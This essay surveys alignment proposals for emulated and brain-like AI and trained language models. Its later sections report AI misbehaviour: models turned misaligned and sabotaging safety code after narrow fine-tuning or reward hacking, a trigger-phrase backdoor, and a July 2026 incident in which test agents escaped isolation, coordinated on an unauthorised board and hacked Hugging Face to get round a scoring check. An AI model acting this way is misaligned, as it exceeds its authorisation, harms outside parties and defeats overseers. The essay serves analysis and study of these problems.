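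The assumptions behind a proof are written down, so critics can attack them one at a time. Maria's friends' confidence also rests on assumptions, such as that she gets tired, will die one day, needs other people and could go to prison. Her friends have probably never thought of these as assumptions, because these things are true of everyone they know.

Developers could combine the two kinds of knowledge by running Maria inside a container, a program that limits her speed, prevents copying and editing, and controls her access to networks. People would write the container as ordinary software, so they could specify and perhaps prove what it does. As long as it worked, her circumstances would stay closer to those in which her friends knew her. But she would also be no more capable than the original Maria, so anyone who controlled the container and wanted more from her would have a reason to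 loosen the limits.

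## Building AI on the brain's principles

Engineers could also build a brain-like AI that works on the brain's principles but isn't a copy of Maria or anyone else. It would have no past life to examine and no friends to vouch for it, so predictions of its behaviour would have to rely on what is true of people in general. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* describes this approach as less safe than either emulation or de novo AI, but some researchers who model the brain think it may have advantages.

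### Human nature as evidence

People who write about AI safety often warn against thinking of machines as human. Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017) argue in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that this warning doesn't apply to a machine whose makers imitate the essential computations of human thought. If the machine learns as people do and wants things for the same reasons, psychology is evidence about what it will do. For example, hungry people become irritable, so a machine with a working copy of hunger might too, though the same fact is no evidence about how a route planner will behave.

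Jilk and colleagues also answered the objection that nobody could verify such a machine. They thought every design for a general AI had this problem, because the real world is unpredictable and no program can work out in advance whether an arbitrary action is acceptable. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016), Jilk had already criticised the usual alternative, which places a logical decision-maker that engineers can verify inside a larger machine that perceives and acts. A proof about the decision-maker covers only its intentions. A self-driving car might provably never decide to hit a person, and still hit one because its vision system mistook them for a traffic cone. Engineers could add a filter that blocks forbidden actions, but a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that they could add the same filter to a brain-like machine.

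This comparison is fair for actions but less fair for aims, which the Singularity Institute wanted to prove things about. A logical decision-maker has a written goal that people can read, and a brain-like machine probably doesn't.

Jilk and colleagues hoped to make their machine friendly through its drives. A drive is a built-in motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, that works before the mind has any concepts. They suggested that a mind may need drives toward social contact to learn to think at all. A baby that took no interest in people, for example, might never learn to talk. If they are right, a capable machine has to be sociable, and its builders can then add drives to cooperate and to care for others, and give it a good upbringing.

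They also wanted to copy satiation, the way a hungry person stops wanting food after a meal. Suppose a machine gets one point for its first paperclip and half as much for each paperclip as for the one before. Its total can never exceed two points, and ten paperclips are enough to earn 99.9% of that. It would have very little reason to turn the planet into paperclips. But people who have just eaten still store food for later. If the machine's satiation wears off every day, it has a reason to secure its future supply, and a very capable machine might do a great deal to secure it.

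A co-author of the paper, apparently Herd, has since given up its optimistic conclusions. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he writes that he still accepts much of the reasoning, but only half accepted the conclusions in 2017, as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he calls the approach inadequate for two reasons. A brain-like machine probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. People also behave well partly because of the society they live in, which wouldn't constrain an AI in the same way even if it had those instincts.

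He cites slavery and genocide to support the second reason. He doesn't think psychopaths or false beliefs can explain these on their own. Many people with normal instincts convinced themselves that the victims weren't really human, or kept quiet because speaking up would have endangered their families. If human behaviour is evidence about a brain-like machine, that evidence includes how these people behaved.

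Other writers disagree about whether the comparison with people is useful. A commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* calls it ridiculous to fear the comparison, since people are almost the only things known to think. Drexler objects to assuming that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as single bodies that had to survive to reproduce, and engineers don't have to build AI that way.

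Both can be right, because a comparison between a machine and the brain holds only where the two are alike. A machine that learns as people do may well need years of practice and make childish mistakes along the way. But if kindness comes from a different part of the brain, we can't infer that the machine will also be kind.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that it does. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the folded outer layer, and the cerebellum. Its signals start out useless and become useful only through learning from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up less than 10%.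 Its circuits come from the genes and do specific jobs, such as causing goosebumps in the cold.

The steering part also sends the learning part a reward signal, which strengthens whatever led to it. Byrnes thinks humans and squirrels learn in roughly similar ways but get rewards for different things, such as high status for a human and buried nuts for a squirrel. Similarly, one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

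This division could explain why mammals process what they see twice. A mouse runs away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes can't connect it to the escape reaction because it isn't fixed in advance which neurons will recognise them. The mouse therefore needs a second, inborn detector in its brainstem. The same difficulty applies to a human drive to help friends, since the brainstem has no inborn concept of a friend.

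If Byrnes is right, developers could get human-level ability by copying the learning part and leaving out most, but not all, of the steering part. He points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that MuZero, a program that learned to play board games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Jeff Hawkins, who also builds AI based on the brain, has argued that a cortex has no goals and is therefore no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build one without attaching something that gives it goals.

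Developers would probably include a drive for curiosity, and perhaps one to pay attention to human speech, because the machine might not become intelligent without them. They could leave out compassion and guilt, which nobody knows how to program. To make the machine useful, they might invent a drive that no animal has had, such as one to increase a bank balance. This would work well until the machine became clever enough to hack the bank. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to have motives very unlike a human's unless somebody works to prevent it.

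Jilk and colleagues hoped that capable machines would need social drives anyway. Byrnes's main evidence against this is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. They are an imperfect test because they have some social drives (Byrnes notes that they would rather manipulate people than toys) and grew up among people who had the rest. But the 2017 argument works only if the drives that make a mind capable are the same ones that make it kind. An interest in what people say may be enough for learning a language, and someone can have that interest without being kind, as con artists do.

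Neuroscientists haven't settled whether the cortex starts from nothing. According to Byrnes, Randall O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, accepts that it does, while Steven Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists think it has inborn modules for particular tasks. If Pinker's side is right, a faithful copy of the cortex might come with some human inclinations, but it would be harder to make. The evidence that social motives depend on the steering part is stronger. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus of rodents that control parenting, and others that control aggression.

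### From approval to honesty

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) examines how programmers might use human social drives in an AI. The two main drives are "sympathy reward" and "approval reward". Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you and unpleasant to think that a friend feels bad about you.

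He illustrates approval with a man named Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends admire people who know about wine. When he talks about it, they look pleased with him, and his steering part sends a reward. His learning part starts to predict the reward, so he comes to enjoy just imagining what his friends would think. Eventually he takes pride in his knowledge of wine even when he is alone. The goal came from a general drive and the people he happened to admire, not from anything specific to wine in his genes.

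Programmers could try to make an AI honest in the same way. They would choose a person for it to admire, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, and let Hugh show approval when the AI is honest. But suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers, including five lies he didn't notice. The rule "be honest" explains 95 of the rewards, while "seem honest to Hugh" explains all 100. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest first anyway, because how it comes across immediately affects Hugh's reaction. The AI would then want status and be willing to lie to get it.

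Byrnes therefore prefers a second route, which starts with the person's own likes or dislikes. Bob, for example, might love the taste of wine. He then admires other people who love it, wants to be someone they would admire, and so becomes proud of his expertise. An AI could start with a dislike of being confused. It would then come to admire clear and truthful thinkers and take pride in being one, including when it explains things to people. Byrnes believes he became scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way.

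The second route depends less on fooling Hugh, but Byrnes isn't sure how it works. It may partly involve thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people activating each other in the brain. If this were only a mistaken belief that other people share your tastes, an intelligent AI would soon correct it and lose the motive. He now leans toward an explanation that doesn't need a false belief, but hasn't worked out the details. He admits that someone who knew about algorithms but not about people would never propose such a convoluted way to make a machine honest.

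### What programmers would need to know

For either drive to work, the AI must have concepts of human emotions, and the reward program must be able to find them. As with the mouse, nobody knows in advance where in the learning part the concept of "pleased with me" will end up. Byrnes considers giving the AI emotions of its own, so that it can recognise them in others as people do. Alternatively, programmers could let it watch many videos of people and then search its network for the right concepts. Either approach would benefit from a complete model of human emotions, which doesn't exist. Byrnes thinks somebody might produce one from a full human connectome and an enormous amount of interpretation.

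The AI must also think about people's feelings at the right moments. Programmers could reward it for paying attention to faces and voices, since good detectors for both already exist. Finally, it needs real conversations, because watching videos can teach it sympathy but not what it is like when somebody approves of it.

Programmers would also have to decide what to leave out. In Byrnes's theory, the same circuits that produce sympathy for friends produce pleasure in the suffering of enemies. Programmers could try to make the AI regard everyone as a friend, but people may understand spite in others partly by briefly feeling something like it, so an AI without any spite might misread people. Byrnes suggests that programmers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, also recommends borrowing only what is useful for safety,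 and notes that many of the relevant abilities are among those scientists understand least.

In *Two paths forward*, a later post in his series, Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving human family would not replace this work. In his model, a hug is rewarding only to something with a drive that makes it so. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) has more faith in upbringing, but he also wants suitable inborn traits. He would teach values in stages, starting while the machine is still simple, much as people house-train a puppy before it can get into serious trouble.

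Even then, Minai expects only "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. The independence and creativity that make a general AI useful also enable it to deceive people. His standard is reasonable for a colleague or a dog, but it may be too low for a superintelligence. A machine that made a million decisions a day, 99.99% of them acceptable, would still make 100 unacceptable ones.

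Byrnes thinks the few drives needed for intelligence could be easy to program, while the social ones may be "a frightfully complicated mess". Developers could then have a working brain-like AI well before anyone knows how to make it care about people. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily be sooner or later.

### What the drives would secure

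Sympathy alone would not produce a friendly machine. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to prevent this, because most people would be horrified by the plan, and an AI that takes pride in respecting their wishes would not want to be the sort of machine that would do it.

In his *Notes*, Byrnes worries that the AI might care about the wrong things. People's sympathy doesn't have fixed limits. Some people feel sympathy for flies, and many have felt none for other humans. An AI might ignore people as most of us ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

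He also asks whether approval works only among equals, which was the objection to human goodness in the 2009 exchange. He presents the arguments as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist points out that many people are honest because they imagine getting caught, whereas a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. If it only wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

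The optimist replies that people also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes notices that he feels bad about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them if he is sure he is right. This suggests that pride, not fear, keeps him honest. He concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

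The optimist is still relying on introspection, and he has never had such power. His one historical example is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Some would dispute the example, because Lee's government jailed political opponents without trial.

Another danger is that sympathy slowly overrides approval. An AI that wanted everyone to be blissful, but also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually change the norms until people welcomed the heroin. The optimist expects that an AI with enough foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be about right. That doesn't follow, because the effect might jump from too little to too much, or the right strength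 might change as the AI becomes more capable. Byrnes accepts that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

### Self-modification

Byrnes says little about whether the drives would survive an AI rewriting itself. In a footnote, he writes that he thinks his plans would be stable if they work at all, but he hasn't considered the question very carefully. The natural argument for stability is the one about Gandhi's pill, which implies that an AI proud of its honesty would refuse to turn itself into a liar.

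But people aren't equally attached to all their drives. Many would happily take a pill that made them care less about what others think. An AI might feel the same way about its approval drive and, unlike a person, could delete that drive from its source code. Its pride in being honest might survive without the drive that created it, or might fade over the years. Nobody can test which would happen in people, because no such pill exists.

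The AI's values could also change without any rewriting, since a brain-like machine never stops learning. Suppose its trainers reward it whenever a camera shows Hugh looking pleased. If they never stop, the AI may learn to fake the video. If they stop early, what it learned from the rewards may no longer fit its later understanding of the world, which is the ontology problem again. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but leans toward letting the AI's values keep developing, as human values do, and relying on its foresight to protect the important ones.

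Inspecting the machine won't easily solve this. Anyone can read the code for its drives, as with a formal specification, but the goals that develop from those drives aren't written in that code. Byrnes expects the machine's knowledge to consist of millions of unlabelled entries that change as it learns, so its owners would have to keep pausing it to check them, while a less careful company let its own machine run.

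Because of these doubts, he would have the first such AI think about how to protect people from dangerous AI and explain its conclusions to them, rather than ask it to run the world. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the others he can think of seem even worse to him.

### Thousands of weak constraints

In 2014, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave a different reason to expect a brain-like machine to be stable. He was criticising stories in which engineers tell an AI to make people happy and it puts everybody on a drip of some pleasure-inducing chemical, much like the heroin story. He thought these stories assumed a particular design, in which the AI reasons strictly from a single formula and follows the result, however absurd.

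Brains seem to work by satisfying many weak constraints at once. When you read a smudged word, you settle on the reading that best fits the shapes of the letters, the rest of the sentence and the subject of the page. No single clue decides the reading, so one misleading clue rarely causes a mistake. Loosemore proposed building an AI's motives in the same way. A plan to drug everyone would then conflict with thousands of things the AI had learned about happiness, such as that people like to make their own choices and that they scream when someone straps them down.

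This would help with the problem of the missing term, because with thousands of overlapping constraints, leaving one out would matter much less. Suppose a plan must pass a majority of 101 constraints, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a terrible plan. The chance that a terrible plan gets through is less than one in 10²², compared with one in ten for a single formula with the same error rate.

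One reply is that these constraints may affect only what the machine knows. A machine can know that people hate a plan and still carry it out, as with the smiley faces. Loosemore's design avoids this only if the constraints also determine what the machine wants. In Byrnes's model, they could determine that only if the steering part had rewarded the machine for caring about them, so somebody would still have to design the right drives.

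Another reply is that a machine that minimizes the sum of its constraint violations is still following a formula. It would then differ from a brain in how hard it searches. A brain usually settles for a plan that fits well enough, while a more powerful machine might examine a vast number of plans and choose the one that best satisfies the constraints. The figure of one in 10²² applies to a plthat was not selected for its ability to get approval, but this search would select for that ability. The errors might also not be independent, since all the constraints come from the same upbringing.

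Loosemore's proposal is more convincing as protection against accidental damage to a few constraints than against a machine that searches very hard or changes slowly. If the constraints keep adjusting to one another, they could all drift in the same direction, and the machine's plans would still satisfy them at each step.

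## What trained networks show about both proposals

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained networks. Neither proposal produced them, but how they turned out is evidence about both sides' predictions.

A language model starts as a network full of random numbers. It receives part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the actual next word, and repeats this over trillions of words. To predict the next line of a condolence letter, the network needs something that works like knowledge of grief. At this stage it will continue any text, including one written by a swindler.

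The developers then train the network on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests, the network makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The developers' written instructions, including those for the people who compare answers, determine what gets rewarded, but if the finished model has aims, they are whatever the training happened to produce.

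The success of these networks counts against Yudkowsky's view that progress requires understanding, and equally against the 2009 questioner's view that ignoring the brain meant reinventing the wheel. The safety arguments hold up better, since a trained network has no written goal to read and no past life to examine.

### Whether the networks are brain-like anyway

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, predicted that advanced AI would use many of the brain's principles without exactly simulating its circuits. He later claimed that events had proved him right, because brain-inspired networks had won out over other approaches, needed a long education as people do, and had more human-like limitations than his opponents expected.

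He deserves credit for the first. Artificial neurons loosely imitate real ones, and in 2009 few people on either side expected them to work so well. But engineers chose most of the other parts because they worked, and neuroscientists haven't found that the brain uses the procedure that trains language models.

A network's training is long but not much like a child's education. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as many. Image networks can also mistake one object for another when somebody changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Cannell's side replies that those networks are far smaller than a brain, and that people shown some of these altered images guess the network's wrong answer more often than chance.

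Researchers have also compared language models with the brain directly. They scan volunteers' brains as they read sentences, then give a model the same sentences and record its internal activity. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity, and test it on sentences they held back. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 models this way in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). On some sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the brain activity that could be predicted given the noise.

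More recent work suggests the likeness is narrower. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The models matched the brain's language areas more closely as they learned grammar, and the match depended much less on their growing knowledge and reasoning. Once the models were better than people at predicting words, further improvement no longer went with a closer match.

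The measure may also overstate how similar the models are to the brain, since both can respond to sentence length without having much else in common. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed recordings from the 2021 study. In one set, the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what the models had predicted.

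Byrnes thinks language models and people differ in how they turn knowledge into action. When a language model learns to predict what a person would write next, those predictions become its own behaviour. A person who can predict exactly what a rude neighbour will say imitates the neighbour only if some part of them wants to. In his account, that desire comes from the brain's steering part, and a language model has learned mostly without an equivalent. A model may therefore seem kind because it learned from the writing of people who had kind drives.

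If he is right, the good behaviour of language models is poor evidence about brain-like AI, which would not get its behaviour by imitation. The scanner studies don't settle the matter because they measure how a system represents sentences, and a machine could represent sentences as we do without having any of our motives.

### Knowing and caring

Long before language models could hold a conversation, Loosemore argued that the Institute's disaster stories were self-contradictory, because a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also know that nobody wanted to be drugged into happiness. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in 2013 that the machine would know this but might not care.

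Bensinger replies that the programmers have to write the seed AI's goal before any machine can understand the sentence "be friendly" or help them with the code. They write an imperfect substitute, and the AI acts on it. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to see exactly what they meant, but by then it is judging every possible change to itself by the goal it already has.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) imagined the programmers telling the machine that its plan must result from a reasoning error. The machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its calculations short. He thought it would be incoherent for a machine to know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and rewrite itself to be safe.

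He also attacked a version of the story in which the AI is supposed to check its plans with the programmers, but rewires their brains so that they will say yes. He asked why an AI that has to check before acting would operate on them without checking first. This is a good objection if the machine has a rule about checking first, but it doesn't work if the machine's goal is to obtain as much approval as possible, which was the case Yudkowsky had described.

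The main argument has a similar gap. Doubting your own reasoning can correct false beliefs, but the plan to drug everyone needn't depend on any. An AI with the goal of maximizing a pleasure score could reason soundly, agree that people would hate the plan and that the programmers had made a terrible mistake when they wrote the goal, and still follow the plan.

Bensinger's reply depended on a different order of steps from the one used to train language models. These models first learn what "friendly" means, and developers then train them to act on instructions that use the word. This made it possible to hope that the understanding would come in time to help.

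### What GPT-4 was evidence of

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should now expect the problem to be easier than it had thought. His claim was about value identification, the task of producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones and that people can use. He didn't accuse MIRI of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. A machine could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did answer, and its moral judgements were roughly as good as an average person's.

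He had evidence that MIRI once expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

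A year after the post, Barnett said he had worded it carelessly and restated its main point. Around 2015, he said, many people on LessWrong imagined an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal literally and to an extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky answered that he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and that only the second was hard. He compared progress on the first to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but was never held back by the lack of them. In his account, the complexity of human values mattered because it meant that so much had to be put into the preferences.

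One reader thought GPT-4 might have made the specification short, since a program can now contain a short line that means "ask the model what is good". Another replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. A third objected that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. A language model is more convenient, but the AI still needs the goal of acting on the model's answers, and those answers have to be good enough.

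Soares doubted that it would be. Answering everyday moral questions as well as a person does is different from naming a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue with all its power. He thought that small errors in a model's understanding of how people reflect could lead to large differences in the result. As a test, he proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an idea like extrapolated volition. Even if it did, that would show only that the model had noticed the difficulty.

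There was also a mathematical objection. Training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the feedback, so the right goal's chances depend on how simple it is compared with its rivals. Suppose that "do what is good for people" takes 1,000 bits to describe to a crude model, and "do what people will praise" takes 990. A better model already has both concepts, so the descriptions take only 30 bits and 20. Both goals are now much easier to specify, but if each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the wrong one is still about 1,000 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

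Barnett was right that a usable judge of ordinary outcomes arrived early and with fairly little effort, and that the literal-minded broom poorly describes how language models follow instructions. But as MIRI pointed out, this doesn't settle what a system will do with its knowledge. The dispute has since moved toward how much people need AI to care about them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely rather than one that pursues long-term goals as hard as possible. This aim tolerates more errors in the AI's motives, which would make developers' task easier, provided the system keeps to its instructions when it is struggling to succeed.

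### Narrow training with broad effects

Feedback changes a network's behavior, but its developers can't always tell how far the change will spread. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which somebody asks for code and gets code with a security flaw and no warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or said that AIs should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

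A second group of models learned from the same flawed code, but in their examples the user asked for the code to use in teaching a security class. These models behaved normally, apparently because this request changed what the code implied about whoever supplied it. The researchers also trained a model that misbehaved only when the question contained a certain phrase, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

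Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that experts surveyed before these results were published found them highly unexpected. The team produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and in much smaller models.

An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary training on feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.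 When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%, although the model continued to cheat.

These experiments support the Institute's fear that a small change could unintentionally damage a system's aims. More encouragingly, they also suggest that human values are not hundreds of unconnected terms, since teaching a model to write bad code also changed its opinion of dictators. The network seems to store many kinds of bad conduct close together, so good conduct may spread as well. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model damaged in this way. But the same code taught one model to be malicious and another to act as a teacher, so it is hard to predict what a network will learn from its training.

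### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full abilities, it used fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent (a running copy of a model that can take actions) was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many agents found ways to communicate and get online, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

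METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which was more than half of those that used the board but a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

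The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and they soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they spent days looking for a way around this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't contain it, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

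The agents' written reasoning bears on the argument about knowing and caring. One of them noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Loosemore expected a machine's knowledge of its makers' intentions to correct its behaviour, but these agents understood those intentions well enough to describe them and still acted against them. The case also limits Barnett's optimism, since models that usually do what people mean stopped doing so when the task was impossible and they had a very long time to work on it.

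This doesn't prove that the agents had a lasting goal of their own. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do that. A network's written reasoning may also leave out some of what produces its actions.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings and looked for hidden files, and some of this earned rewards. Unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this began when models trained to work in teams carried the habit into settings where it wasn't permitted. These are the company's own conclusions, and it says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed". METR's inquiry did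 not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

METR's findings have limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that took the team some time to catch, and the team couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

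Better prediction might have been possible. An OpenAI team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related failure in early July didn't know how much it mattered. The company measured the rise in cheating only afterwards, once it had learned what to look for and improved its monitoring tools.

No one can say whether either of the older proposals would have done better, because nobody has a formally specified general AI or an emulated person to give the same tasks. A specification of only "get a passing score" would have allowed the same cheating, even if the system were proven to follow it. Proofs about the software that was supposed to isolate the agents might have helped more, and engineers can already write some of them. A copied person might have recognised that a task was impossible and given up, as most people would.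 But people give up partly because they get tired and have other things to do, and anyone running an emulation for its work would be tempted to remove both reasons.

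## Whether emulation should come first

Some of the Singularity Institute's researchers hoped somebody would emulate a human brain before anyone built a superintelligence. They still expected a designed AI in the end, but wanted emulated people to design it.

### A lead of four thousand years

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with emulations would not stay the same for long. If human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can design one faster. Emulation would therefore lead to AI unless something permanently stopped the research, and the important question was whether emulations would make the later development of AI safer.

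Her main reason was the speed of emulated researchers. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leading team in a race for AI were also four years ahead, developed emulation first, and had enough computers to run its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety before a rival caught up.

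That figure is the lead multiplied by the speed, so it depends on the hardware. At five times human speed, the upper end of the estimate for the first emulations, the same lead would give them 20 years. The speed-up also applies only to thinking, so a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a month-long laboratory experiment as a wait of 83 years.

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, gave three ways in which emulations could make the later AI safer. People could choose whom to copy and design institutions for the copies in advance, because they already know a lot about human psychology. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would let them monitor AIs less like humans more closely. If a new AI took a day to become dangerous, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of almost three years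 to notice.

The third way concerns how researchers would build the AI. Computers would seem slow to a fast emulation. An hour-long test run would feel like six weeks, while an hour of thought would still feel like an hour. Emulated researchers would therefore have more reason to work out a theory and less reason to rely on trial and error. The Institute already wanted people to build AI this way. In her talk, Salamon connected this to Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Faster computers would also speed up the emulations, so the drop would stop from their point of view.

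She thought emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome, but she also saw problems with it. A group of copies of one person might seize power, competition might wear away human values, and moral objections might prevent the strict testing that would make emulations most useful.

One weakness is that the people trying to build AI carelessly could also be emulated. If both sides think 1,000 times faster, the careful side gains no advantage, and both finish sooner. The careful team gets its 4,000 years only if it controls most of the emulations, or if whoever does control them is in no hurry. The second possibility is plausible, because a group that already controlled the world's fastest researchers would have less to gain from rushing to build an AI it might not be able to control.

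### The shared ingredients

Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how the brain processes information. She thought hardware would be hard to speed up and neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra research money might help there. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI.

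Suppose an emulation project discovers the rules by which synapses in the cortex change with experience. The project would still have to scan a whole brain, correct the tracing and fill in the missing chemistry, which might take decades. An AI company could try the rules in an artificial network the following week. It could leave out a person's memories and motives, including the parts that were supposed to make an emulation safe.

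In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed the risk that an attempt at emulation might produce brain-like AI instead. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), he considered brain-like AI more dangerous than either emulation or de novo AI. It would be messier than de novo AI, so giving it a chosen set of values would be harder, and it would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation gets from the person it copies. Bostrom concluded that promoting de novo AI might therefore be better, even for someone who thinks emulation is safer.

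Eth draws the ranking as a J-shaped curve. As a machine becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls because the machine gets messier, then rises steeply near the end because the machine starts to have human values. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements. Jilk and colleagues were more hopeful about brain-like AI, but Byrnes's doubts support ranking it lowest, at least if it arrives soon.

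### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom also preferred that de novo AI come first because humanity would then face one dangerous transition instead of two. De novo AI can probably become more powerful than any emulation, because the structure of the human brain doesn't limit it. So if emulation comes first, humanity has to survive its arrival and then the arrival of de novo AI as well.

Eth accepts that humanity would face two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to de novo AI, and argues that the first would make the second much safer. Suppose humanity has a 14% chance of surviving de novo AI without help from emulations, and an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of emulation. Developing emulation first then improves humanity's chance of survival only if the emulations raise the 14% to more than 17.5%, because 80% of 17.5% is 14%. If the chance of surviving the arrival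 of emulation is 50%, they have to raise it to more than 28%.

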